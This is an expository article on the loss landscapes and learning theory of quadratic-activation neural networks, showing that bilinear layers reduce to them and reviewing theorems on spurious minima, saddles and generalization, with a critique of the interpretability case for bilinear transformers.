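# Optimization and learning theory of quadratic-activation neural networks, and what it says about bilinear transformers

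## Quadratic activations, bilinear layers and the matrix they share

A neural network is a function with many weights, which training adjusts so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A hidden unit, or neuron, usually takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The most familiar activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The quadratic activation, σ(z) = z², squares the weighted sum instead. A quadratic network has one hidden layer of these neurons and outputs a weighted sum of the squares.

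Few engineers choose quadratic activations for performance. Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Training Quantized Neural Networks to Global Optimality via Semidefinite Programming*, cite experiments in which deep networks with the activation t + 0.1t² classified 95% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, against 96% for ReLU, and 76% against 81% on CIFAR-100. They also mention a practical use in homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data and handles additions and multiplications easily but other operations badly. Theorists have used quadratic activations as second-order approximations of general ones (*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, 2018). Their main attraction, though, is that a quadratic network can be represented by a symmetric matrix. So can each output of a bilinear layer, a component that some interpretability researchers want to use in language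 models.

### From weights to a matrix

Let the input x be a list of d numbers and let the hidden layer have m neurons, its width. Write wᵢ for the weights of neuron i and aᵢ for the weight that its square receives in the output. Because (wᵢᵀx)² = xᵀwᵢwᵢᵀx, two lines suffice:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢᵀx)² = xᵀ(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ)x

f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = WᵀAW

Here W is the matrix whose rows are the wᵢ, and A is the diagonal matrix of output weights. If every output weight is 1, A is the identity and S = WᵀW. The product xᵀSx expands to the sum of Sⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all pairs of inputs, so Sⱼₖ is the weight on xⱼxₖ, which is why S is called the interaction matrix.

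The function is nonlinear in W but linear in S, so each training example, an input x with its label y, gives one linear equation, xᵀSx = y, in the unknown entries of S. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, base their whole analysis on replacing the nonlinear problem with this linear one. The number of unknowns also doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, which is 5,050 for inputs of dimension 100.

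Different weights W can give the same matrix S. For example, x₁² + x₂² can be computed by two neurons that each read one input, or by two neurons that read the sum and the difference of the inputs, because it equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)². For output weights of +1 and −1, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, identify all the changes of weights that preserve the function. These form a continuous group with m(m−1)/2 dimensions for a network of width m. With activations that take a cube or a higher power, in many cases the only such changes are reordering neurons and rescaling them. The function a quadratic network computes therefore does not determine what its individual neurons compute.

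If all the output weights are positive, f(x) can never be negative, because xᵀWᵀWx is the squared length of Wx. A matrix whose quadratic form is never negative is called positive semidefinite. The network can therefore compute only positive semidefinite forms, and it can compute all of them once m is at least d. Using both positive and negative output weights removes this restriction.

Constant and linear terms need no separate theory. If a fixed 1 is appended to the input, x₁ can be written as x₁·1, a product of two inputs, so the same matrix notation covers it.

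### A bilinear unit is two quadratic neurons

A bilinear layer computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where the matrices L and R each map the input x to a list of hidden values, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D mixes the products into the outputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describe it as a gated linear unit without the gate. Gated linear units, the standard choice in current language models, also multiply two linear maps, but apply an activation to one of them first.

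Take one hidden unit, with row l of L and row r of R. It computes the product of a = lᵀx and b = rᵀx, and school algebra gives

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

So the unit is a difference of two quadratic neurons, one with weights l + r and the other with weights l − r. Conversely, a quadratic neuron is a bilinear unit whose two rows are equal. Bartan and Pilanci prove a version of this reduction with a different identity, which uses three quadratic neurons per bilinear unit instead of two.

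What remains of the difference between the families is how weights are shared. A bilinear layer with h hidden units is a quadratic network with 2h neurons whose output weights come in equal and opposite pairs. The number of input weights is the same on both sides. With several outputs there is another way to put it. Each output of a bilinear layer has its own interaction matrix, and Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, describe the ordinary quadratic layer as the special case in which all the outputs use the same squared directions. (Collected over all outputs, the matrices form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers.)

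The equivalence extends to training by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. With u = (l + r)/√2 and v = (l − r)/√2, the unit equals ½(uᵀx)² − ½(vᵀx)². Changing from (l, r) to (u, v) is a rotation, which preserves both the sum of squared weights and the path of gradient descent. A theorem about gradient descent on quadratic networks with paired output weights therefore also applies to bilinear layers. The equivalence does not extend to training with Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so a rotation changes their path. Abohwo and Mosen train their language models with AdamW, an optimizer of this kind.

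### A two-input example

Consider f(x) = x₁x₂. One bilinear unit computes it, with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1. A quadratic network needs two neurons, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights ¼ and −¼:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At x = (3, 2), the squares (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² are 25 and 1, and a quarter of their difference is 6, which equals x₁x₂. No network with positive output weights can compute x₁x₂, because a sum of squares with positive weights is never negative, while x₁x₂ is negative at (1, −1).

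The interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the two other places:

S = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]

Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives ½(1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives −½(1, −1). A nonzero vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number is an eigenvector, and that number is its eigenvalue. So the weight vectors of the two neurons are eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The output weights have size ¼ instead of ½ because the weight vectors have length √2, and squaring makes each neuron's output twice as large as it would be with a vector of length 1.

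Multiplying out the weights of the bilinear unit directly gives a different matrix, lrᵀ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], and swapping L and R gives [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Both compute x₁x₂. Any square matrix B splits into a symmetric part ½(B + Bᵀ) and an antisymmetric part ½(B − Bᵀ), and the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output xᵀBx. If Cᵀ = −C, then xᵀCx, being a single number, equals its own transpose xᵀCᵀx = −xᵀCx, so it must be zero. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* to discard about half of the information in the raw weights before their analysis.

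The function f determines its symmetric matrix S, since f(eⱼ) = Sⱼⱼ and f(eⱼ + eₖ) − f(eⱼ) − f(eₖ) = 2Sⱼₖ, where eⱼ is the j-th unit vector. Two single-output layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices are equal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues generalize this result to polynomials of any degree.

### Rank, eigenvalues and the nuclear norm

Every symmetric matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Writing S = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ is its eigendecomposition, and it turns the function into

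f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

This is again a quadratic network, with the eigenvectors as neurons and the eigenvalues as output weights. Its neurons are perpendicular and have unit length. If the eigenvalues are all different, it is the only such network that computes f, up to the order of the neurons and the sign of each, which is arbitrary because squaring removes it. Pearce and colleagues point out that such a neuron behaves like an exclusive-or. An input that matches either the positive part or the negative part of v produces a large value, but if it matches both, their contributions cancel.

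They tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. An image classifier had to output "true" if a handwritten digit resembled either one particular image of a 1 or that image's photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. The difference between the two outputs is a function with a single interaction matrix. They trained a bilinear version and found, from the weights alone, one large positive eigenvalue, with the others close to zero. Its eigenvector gave the similarity that the puzzle's designer had used. The result depended on including biases, the constant terms mentioned above, because without them the model found solutions that generalized poorly.

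The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Arjevani and colleagues state that a quadratic network of width m, with output weights of either sign, can compute exactly the functions whose matrices have rank at most m. The rank is therefore the smallest width that can compute the function. Once m reaches d, the network can compute every quadratic form, so extra neurons add no new functions.

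Rank is hard to minimize because it is discontinuous. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 adds as much to it as one of 100. The usual substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a symmetric matrix, these are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so the nuclear norm for x₁x₂ is ½ + ½ = 1. The gradient of a penalty on squared eigenvalues shrinks as an eigenvalue approaches zero, but the gradient of a penalty on absolute values stays the same size, so small eigenvalues reach exactly zero and the rank falls.

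The nuclear norm enters network training through weight decay, a standard penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. When S = WᵀW, S has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is the sum of its eigenvalues. This sum is the trace of S, which equals the sum of all squared weights in W. Erba and colleagues use this identity to show that weight decay on the neurons is a nuclear-norm penalty on S, which favours functions that fewer neurons could compute.

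### Minima, saddles and teachers

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so where it ends up depends on the shape of the loss. A global minimum is a choice of weights with the lowest possible loss. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious if other weights give a lower loss.

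Even a network with one input and one neuron can have a spurious local minimum. Let the output be a(wx)², with both a and w trainable, and let the single training example be x = 1, y = 1. The loss is (aw² − 1)², which is zero at a = 1, w = 1. At a = −1, w = 0 the loss is 1, and no small change can reduce it, because a stays negative and so aw² cannot rise above zero. If the output weight is instead fixed at a = 1, the loss becomes (w² − 1)², and w = 0 is a local maximum. Several of the theorems depend on whether the output weights are fixed or trained.

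At a saddle point the slope is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Suppose the target matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the student is a single neuron with weights w = (w₁, w₂), and the loss is the sum of squared differences between wwᵀ and the target. At w = (0, 1) the student has learned the weaker of the two directions and the loss is 4. Changing the length of w raises the loss, but tilting w slightly to (ε, 1) lowers it to 4 − 2ε² + ε⁴. Gradient descent started exactly at the saddle would stay there, but a small random perturbation is enough for it to escape. Theorists call a loss landscape benign if it has no spurious local minima and every saddle has a downhill direction of this kind.

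The target matrix in that example is known in advance, which is typical of the field. In the teacher-student setup, a fixed network (the teacher) labels the inputs, and a second network (the student) trains on the labelled examples. Since the researcher knows the right answer, they can measure whether the student has found it and how many examples that took. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) calls the teacher's weights "planted". Erba and colleagues draw the inputs from a Gaussian distribution, label them with a quadratic teacher, with or without random noise, and measure the error on fresh inputs. They choose a teacher that the student can represent, because anything beyond a quadratic form would act as noise for the student.

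Arjevani and colleagues show that training a quadratic student on a quadratic teacher amounts to finding the best low-rank approximation to the teacher's matrix, under a distance that depends on the input distribution. For Gaussian inputs, they can list every point where the gradient is zero. For generic input distributions, there are in general exponentially more such points. They warn that theory based only on Gaussian data may be misleading. Real inputs, such as the activations inside a language model, need not be Gaussian.

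### Sharkey's case for bilinear layers

Theorists had been studying quadratic networks for years when bilinear layers caught the attention of interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. These researchers were having trouble explaining MLP layers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, wrote small transformers without MLP layers as sums of terms that a person could examine one by one. It reported much less success with MLP layers and called this gap a major weakness.

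*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed replacing a transformer's ReLU MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of its parameters, with bilinear layers, because a bilinear layer can be expanded into separate terms and a ReLU layer cannot. In a one-layer transformer, the input to the bilinear layer is the current token's representation plus the attention heads' output. Multiplying two linear maps of that sum produces four kinds of term: both factors from the token, both from attention, and two mixed kinds. Sharkey writes out the full expression for one layer and leaves deeper models to the reader. The expansion takes the attention pattern as given. That pattern still comes from a softmax, a nonlinear function that bilinear layers do not simplify; later work replaces the softmax with products of linear scores.

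His second argument concerns how a layer builds its output from features, the directions in activation space that seem to represent something. We can describe any MLP layer as a linear map followed by a modifier that rescales its outputs. For ReLU, the modifier is 1 where a neuron is on and 0 where it is off, and the only general way to find out which neurons are on is to run the layer, which makes the explanation circular. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is one of the two linear maps, so we can read it off the weights. The output is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of input features, which Sharkey calls additively pairwise, whereas in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. This is an advantage for a single layer, but a layer with a thousand active features still has about half a million pairs, and a second bilinear layer on top of the first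 multiplies four features together.

At small scale, there is fairly good evidence that bilinear layers perform nearly as well as gated ones. Sharkey relied on earlier tests at about 120 million parameters and said that performance at larger scales was unknown. Pearce and colleagues trained transformers of roughly 30 million parameters on simple stories and found that SwiGLU, the gated unit now common in large models, reached the bilinear model's loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.336 and 1.337. A bigger obstacle is that the models people use have gates. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the gate from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, and after 400 million tokens of further training its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a gated copy. This is only one small model, but it shows that conversion is possible,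 so *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that anyone who wants a bilinear MLP must train from scratch.

In his introduction and conclusion, Sharkey suggested that an exact expression for the network might let researchers compare circuits, the sub-computations inside a model, across different models, and infer behaviour without running the model. He also hoped that researchers could analyse the learning dynamics of bilinear models and predict which kinds of circuits would emerge, as others had done for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. He thought this might matter for safety, since it could expose dangerous behaviour before it appeared. He offered this as a possible research direction, and the note contains no theorem about training. It also does not cite the work on quadratic networks, although a single bilinear layer is a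 quadratic network by the identity for ab, and Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had proved results about training such networks six years earlier.

### Three senses of "tractable"

The claim that bilinear models are easier to analyse can mean three different things, and the sections that follow test them one by one.

With exact algebra, one can write down a network's function from its weights and compare it with another function without approximation. The eigendecomposition does this for one output, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do it for whole networks, using a similarity score that equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. The algebra requires no assumptions about data or training, so it works equally well on a network that has learned nothing useful.

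A training guarantee is a proof that training reaches a global minimum. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove that for any data set the loss has a benign landscape if the width is at least 2d and the output weights are fixed, with at least d of them positive and d negative. This doesn't show that the network at the global minimum will predict well on new data. With up to a constant times d² examples and almost any inputs, their network can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

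For students at least as wide as the input, Erba and colleagues give a formula that predicts the test error without training a network. It requires solving two equations in two unknowns, given the ratio n/d² (n is the number of training examples), the noise, the strength of the weight decay and the distribution of the teacher's eigenvalues. The formula is exact in the limit of large d, and their simulations already agree with it at d = 50. It assumes a quadratic teacher and inputs that are Gaussian or behave as if they were. It depends on the teacher only through its eigenvalues, so it can predict the error without any information about which directions the student has to learn.

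None of the three implies the others. The neuron stuck at a = −1, w = 0 computes the zero function, which is easy to write down, yet its training has failed. Comparing circuits across models, as Sharkey hopes to do, requires only exact algebra. Predicting which circuits will emerge requires more than a training guarantee. With few examples, many different matrices fit the data equally well, and a proof that training ends at one of them does not establish which one, or what the network learns along the way.

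## A wide network with one output: why every local minimum is global

Finding the weights with the lowest loss is hard in general. Blum and Rivest proved in 1989 that training is NP-complete even for a network of three neurons, so probably no algorithm solves every such problem quickly. Yet gradient descent often succeeds in practice, and a common conjecture is that it does so because people train networks with many more neurons than the task requires. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, credit this conjecture to Safran and Shamir and, before them, to Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni et al., 2014) gives efficient methods for some networks, including quadratic ones, and hardness results for others.

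For quadratic networks the conjecture is true, and the proof is short. Suppose the network has one output, output weights fixed at 1, and width m at least d. Then for any training set, with the squared loss, every local minimum is global, and every other point with zero gradient has a direction in which the loss curves downward. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved this for labels that come from a quadratic teacher. Du and Lee extended it to arbitrary labels and any smooth convex loss, with weight decay included.

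### The proof

Let rᵢ = xᵢᵀWᵀWxᵢ − yᵢ be the residual on example i, the network's output minus the label. The loss L(W) is the sum of the squared residuals. One d × d matrix collects them:

M = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

For any direction u, the number uᵀMu equals Σᵢ rᵢ(uᵀxᵢ)². It is negative when the outputs are, on balance, too low on inputs that point along u, and positive when they are too high.

Move the weights from W to W + tU, where U is any matrix of the same shape and t is a small number. Residual i becomes rᵢ + 2t(Wxᵢ)·(Uxᵢ) + t²|Uxᵢ|². Squaring and adding up gives

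L(W + tU) = L(W) + 4t Σᵢ rᵢ(Wxᵢ)·(Uxᵢ) + t²[2 Σᵢ rᵢ|Uxᵢ|² + 4 Σᵢ ((Wxᵢ)·(Uxᵢ))²] + terms in t³ and t⁴

The sum in the t term pairs each entry of U with the same entry of WM. At a point of zero slope it vanishes for every U, which is possible only if

WM = 0

So M sends the weight vector of every neuron to zero.

Now suppose that the m weight vectors are linearly dependent. Then there is a list a of m numbers, not all zero, with aᵀW = 0. Call it a spare direction; a neuron whose weights are all zero provides one. Scale a to length 1, pick any input direction u, and add t·aₖ·u to the weights of each neuron k. In the formula this is U = auᵀ. The products (Wxᵢ)·(Uxᵢ) equal (aᵀWxᵢ)(uᵀxᵢ), which is zero, so most of the expansion disappears:

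L(W + t·auᵀ) = L(W) + 2t²uᵀMu + t⁴ Σᵢ (uᵀxᵢ)⁴

The change adds only t²(uᵀx)² to the network's function. If uᵀMu were negative for some u, a small t would lower the loss, and W would not be a local minimum. So M is positive semidefinite at any local minimum with a spare direction.

When m is greater than d, a spare direction always exists, because more than d vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. When m equals d, the weight vectors can be linearly independent, but then W is invertible, so WM = 0 implies M = 0, which is also positive semidefinite.

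It remains to show that a stationary point with positive semidefinite M is a global minimum. Let S = WᵀW, let S′ be any other positive semidefinite matrix, and write C(S) for the loss as a function of S. This loss is convex, and expanding the squares gives

C(S′) − C(S) ≥ 2 Σᵢ rᵢxᵢᵀ(S′ − S)xᵢ = 2 tr(MS′) − 2 tr(MS)

The last trace is tr(MWᵀW) = tr(WMWᵀ) = 0. Because M and S′ are both positive semidefinite, tr(MS′) cannot be negative, so C(S′) is at least C(S). Every network with output weights 1 has such a matrix S′, so none has a lower loss.

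The claim about saddles follows from the same argument. If a stationary point is not a global minimum, M has some direction u with uᵀMu < 0. Then M is nonzero, so W has rank below d. This leaves a spare direction a, and adding t·auᵀ to W lowers the loss by about 2t²|uᵀMu|.

This argument does not depend on Gaussian inputs, a teacher or the number of examples. The only property of the squared loss it uses is convexity. For another convex loss, Du and Lee replace the residual with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

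### From the landscape to a trained network

A 2016 theorem of Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues connects a benign landscape to training. It shows that gradient descent with small steps and a random start has probability zero of converging to a saddle that curves downward in some direction. The theorem doesn't bound how long training takes, and Du and Lee also cite *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*.

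Soltanolkotabi and colleagues give a time bound under stronger assumptions: Gaussian inputs, a quadratic teacher whose output weights all have one sign, m greater than d, and a number of examples between a constant times d log d and a constant times d². They show that, with high probability, every point with a nearly zero slope and almost no downward curvature has a loss near zero, which is the minimum here. The bound grows with the nuclear norm of the teacher's matrix. Several known algorithms, including gradient descent with random perturbations, find such points in a number of steps polynomial in the accuracy demanded.

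For the loss on new data, Du and Lee add a bound on the gap between test loss and training loss. Suppose the sum of squared weights is at most B², which weight decay encourages. If the inputs are Gaussian and n is at least d log d, then with high probability

test loss − training loss ≤ constant × B² × √(d/n)

If k₀ neurons with weight vectors of length at most R are enough to fit the data, the number of examples needed for a generalization gap of ε grows like d·k₀²·R⁴/ε², regardless of the trained network's width. If the inputs are only assumed to have a maximum length, the bound is weaker. It requires about d² examples when that length is √d, which is roughly the length of a Gaussian vector.

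The bound assumes a limit on how fast the loss changes with the output. The logistic loss meets this assumption but the squared loss does not, so the bound does not directly cover the setting of the proof above. The constant is also unspecified, so the bound shows how the gap scales but cannot be used to compute the test error of a particular network.

### What goes wrong with one neuron too few

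The proof uses m ≥ d only once. If m < d, the weight vectors can be independent without spanning the input space. There is then no spare direction, and WM = 0 implies only that M vanishes on the span of the weight vectors. M can still have a negative eigenvalue with an eigenvector outside that span.

A small example shows this happening. The inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the teacher is 2x₁² + x₂², so the labels are 2, 1, 3 and 3. The student has a single neuron, with output (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². At w = (0, √(7/3)) it computes (7/3)x₂², and its residuals are −2, 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3, which gives a loss of 20/3. Adding up rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ gives

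M = [[−10/3, 0], [0, 0]]

Mw = 0, so the slope is zero. The entry −10/3 means that the network's outputs are too low along x₁, which the student does not use. To use x₁, the neuron has to tilt to (ε, √(7/3)). This lowers the loss by (20/3)ε² by adding some of the missing x₁² term, but it also adds a product of x₁ and x₂ that the teacher does not have, which raises the loss by (56/3)ε². The loss therefore rises by 12ε² overall, so the point is a local minimum. The best single neuron computes (8/3)x₁² and has a loss of 5/3. Any path to it from the local minimum passes through a loss of at least 32/3.

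Adding a second neuron with zero weights removes the trap. Moving this neuron to (ε, 0) lowers the loss from 20/3 to 20/3 − (20/3)ε² + 3ε⁴ for small ε. The new neuron adds its own square to the output, so the move creates no unwanted product. Two neurons can also reproduce the teacher, which brings the loss to zero.

### Output weights of both signs, and the bilinear layer

For fixed output weights of both signs, at least d of each, the theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues requires m ≥ 2d. The factor of two comes from applying the argument above to the positive and negative neurons separately. If the weight vectors of the positive neurons are dependent, one can add a small positive square to the function without changing anything else, so a local minimum requires M to be positive semidefinite. If they are independent, there are exactly d of them, so they span the input space and M = 0.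 In the same way, the negative neurons can add small negative squares, so M must also be negative semidefinite, and therefore zero. The convexity inequality then holds for every symmetric S′, not only the positive semidefinite ones, so the network computes the best possible quadratic form for the data.

This is the version that matters for bilinear layers, because a bilinear layer with one output and h hidden units amounts to h positive and h negative quadratic neurons. The theorem therefore applies when h is at least d and the output weights D are fixed and all nonzero. The hidden layer of an MLP in current transformers is usually several times as wide as its input, so the width condition is easy to meet. The fixed output weights and single output are much less realistic.

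### Training the output weights too

Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, showed that training the output weights brings back spurious minima at any width. Their example uses any number of copies of the stuck neuron from the introduction. The teacher's matrix is positive definite, so every label is positive, while the student has negative output weights and zero hidden weights.

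The theorems with fixed output weights avoid this because training cannot change the signs. In Du and Lee's setting, every neuron can raise the output. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues use d neurons that can raise it and d that can lower it. If the output weights are trainable, a network of any width can reach a point where every neuron has the wrong sign.

Training cannot always flip the signs back. For a neuron with hidden weights w and output weight a, gradient descent with very small steps keeps |w|² − 2a² constant. If a reached zero, this quantity would equal |w|², which cannot be negative. A neuron that starts with |w|² < 2a² therefore keeps the sign of its output weight throughout training. Such starting points fill a region of positive volume, so a random start can land in the trap.

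This failure becomes unlikely as the width grows. If the signs are random, all m output weights have the wrong sign with probability 2⁻ᵐ, although training can also get stuck when too few neurons have the right sign. An experiment by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues fits this account. They randomly drew quadratic teachers with positive output weights and trained students on 100 examples from ten random starts, with random initial signs for the output weights. They counted a teacher as free of spurious minima if all ten runs reached the global minimum. The share of such teachers rose as the number of hidden weights passed the number of examples. This does not contradict the counterexample, because ten runs can easily miss a spurious minimum that training rarely reaches.

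Kazemipour and colleagues fix the loss landscape by adding a term α|x|² to the output, with α trainable. The loss has zero slope in α only when Σᵢ rᵢ|xᵢ|² = 0, and this sum is the trace of M. They show that, except for a set of starting points with probability zero, gradient descent can stop at a point that is not a global minimum only if M is positive or negative semidefinite. A semidefinite matrix with zero trace is the zero matrix, so M = 0 and the point is a global minimum. The result holds for any data when m ≥ d and gradient descent takes small steps. When all inputs have the same length, the extra term is a trainable constant.

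They also give a fix that does not change the network's function, a penalty on the distance between QQᵀ and the identity, where the columns of Q are the neurons' weight vectors. The penalty keeps the weight vectors close to perpendicular, so they span the input space. The best quadratic form still has zero penalty because its eigenvectors are already perpendicular.

Their tests used 1,500 examples with 10-dimensional inputs and labels that were either generated by a random quadratic form or pure noise. They trained 100 networks at each width up to 20 and compared the results with the exact optimum, which for this problem is an ordinary least-squares fit with 55 unknowns. Both repaired versions reached the optimum from width 10 upward, but unmodified networks sometimes did not. The tests used Adam, an optimizer that the theorem does not cover.

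A bilinear layer has no such trap, even if D is trained. Unlike a quadratic neuron, a bilinear unit can reverse its sign by reversing l. Suppose M is not zero at some setting of the weights, and let l and r be the two rows of a hidden unit. If the unit's output weight is zero, l and r can move slightly without changing the output, until lᵀMr is not zero. A small output weight with the opposite sign to lᵀMr then lowers the loss. If no output weight is zero and the slope is zero, then Ml = 0 and Mr = 0 for every unit. The rows l therefore span at most d − 1 dimensions, so if there are at least d of them, they are linearly dependent. This means that suitable small multiples of any vector t can be added to the rows r without changing the function. If t is chosen so that Mt is not zero, the slope at the new point is not zero, so there are points with a lower loss arbitrarily close to the starting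 point. Every local minimum of a bilinear layer with one output and h ≥ d thus has M = 0 and is global. The guarantee is weaker than with fixed D in one respect, because the slope and curvature both vanish when L, R and D are all zero, so the theorem that gradient descent avoids saddles does not apply there.

### Valleys instead of minima

Quadratic networks with trained output weights still have a weaker property, which is that their loss has no spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a region below some loss level from which every continuous path to a global minimum rises above that level. The stuck network with negative output weights is at a local minimum, but it is not in a spurious valley. Its hidden weights are zero, so its output weights can move from negative to positive without changing the loss, after which the hidden weights can grow and the loss falls. Gradient descent does not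 follow this path, because the slope along the flat region is zero.

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* proves that with one output and trained output weights there are no spurious valleys once m ≥ 2d + 1. For several outputs, the paper has only a much larger bound of order d². The proof constructs a path in weight space along which the loss never rises. Because the loss is convex in S, it never rises along the straight line from the current S to the best one. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of S can change continuously along this line, so a network whose neurons are the eigenvectors can change its weights to match, with an output weight passing through zero where its eigenvalue changes sign. The rest of the proof brings the initial weights into this form without changing the function. The paper attributes the factor of two to technicalities. Kazemipour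 and colleagues listed widths between d and 2d as an open question, and Arjevani and colleagues settled it by proving that there are no spurious valleys for any m ≥ d. They also confirmed that bad local minima persist at every width when the output weights are trained.

The threshold d cannot be lowered. For every width up to d − 1, *Spurious Valleys* constructs a data distribution with a valley whose bottom is arbitrarily far above the global minimum, and any path out has to climb just as far. Multiplying all labels by 10 multiplies the losses of a quadratic network by 100, so a single bad example is enough to produce arbitrarily bad ones. The height of the valleys therefore matters less than their positive volume, which means gradient descent can start inside one.

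ReLU and sigmoid networks have no such threshold. The paper shows that, for any width, some data distribution produces spurious valleys. Widening a quadratic network beyond width d doesn't let it compute any new functions, whereas a ReLU network can compute new functions with every added neuron. For a fixed data set, no activation leaves spurious valleys once there are as many neurons as examples. That is a large number of neurons, and a network of that size can fit any labels.

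### Fewer neurons than inputs

A narrow network, with m below d, may or may not have bad minima, depending on the data. Arjevani and colleagues work out the Gaussian case completely. Let T be the teacher's matrix and let the inputs be Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1. With unlimited data, the average squared error of a student with matrix S is

2‖S − T‖² + (tr(S − T))²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Setting the slope to zero forces S to have the same eigenvectors as T. If the eigenvalues of T are all different, one gets every stationary matrix by keeping some r ≤ m eigenvectors of T, dropping the rest, and adding to each kept eigenvalue the sum of the dropped ones divided by r + 2. With the output weights fixed at 1, only the choices that leave no negative eigenvalue remain.

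For the teacher 2x₁² + x₂² and one neuron, the loss has three stationary matrices. Keeping the eigenvalue 2 gives (7/3)x₁² and an error of 8/3, keeping the eigenvalue 1 gives (5/3)x₂² and an error of 32/3, and keeping neither gives an error of 19. Only (7/3)x₁² is a minimum. At (5/3)x₂², rotating the neuron toward x₁ leaves ‖S‖ and the trace unchanged but increases the overlap with the teacher, so the error falls. The same rotation works for any positive semidefinite teacher whenever the student has dropped a larger eigenvalue than one it kept, and an unused neuron can always learn a dropped direction. So with unlimited Gaussian data and output weights of 1, even a narrow student has no spurious minima for such a teacher.

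The student got stuck on x₂² with the four-example data set, although the teacher and the single neuron were the same. The difference comes from the average of x₁²x₂² over the data, called c here. If the loss is scaled so that x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ both average 3, then c = 1 for Gaussian inputs and c = 2 for the four examples. When the neuron sits at the best multiple of x₂² and gains a small weight ε on x₁, the loss changes by (4c² + 4c − 12)ε². This is −4ε² for Gaussian data and +12ε² for the four examples, and the sign changes at c ≈ 1.30. Above that value, adding a small weight on x₁ raises the loss, so the neuron stays at x₂². The number of stationary matrices also rises, from three to five.

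For the general case, Arjevani and colleagues define a teacher-metric discriminant, which describes how optimization behaviour changes with the data distribution. Their warning against relying on Gaussian data matters less for a layer with m ≥ d, because the theorem for wide networks holds for any data.

The condition m ≥ d is also unnecessary when there are few examples. The step of the proof that used a spare direction works at any width. It shows that a stationary point with a spare direction and a positive semidefinite M has a loss no higher than that of any positive semidefinite matrix, whatever its rank. (Du and Lee take this fact from earlier work by Haeffele, Young and Vidal.) So it is enough to show that local minima always have a spare direction. Du and Lee ensure this by adding a small random term to the loss, tr(CWᵀW), where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix.

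The proof counts equations and free quantities. With the added term and weight decay of strength λ, the gradient is zero only where W(M + λI + C) = 0, up to constant factors. If W had m independent rows, the matrix in brackets would have to vanish on an m-dimensional subspace, which imposes m(m+1)/2 equations. The only free quantities in that matrix are the n residuals. If m(m+1)/2 is greater than n, the equations outnumber the residuals, and for a random C the probability of a solution is zero. The rows of W are therefore dependent at every local minimum of the perturbed loss, which leaves a spare direction and makes the minimum global. The required width is about √(2n) whatever the input dimension, so 1,000 examples need a width of 45.

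If C has size at most δ, the original loss at the solution exceeds its minimum by at most δ times the sum of squared weights at the best solution, so a small perturbation adds little loss. But the theorem is about the perturbed loss, and the proof does not exclude spurious minima in the original loss for particular data sets. Du and Lee's abstract and the summary of their result in *Spurious Valleys* both omit the perturbation. The condition is also useful only when n is well below d²/2. Above d²/2, √(2n) is larger than d and the theorem for wide networks is better.

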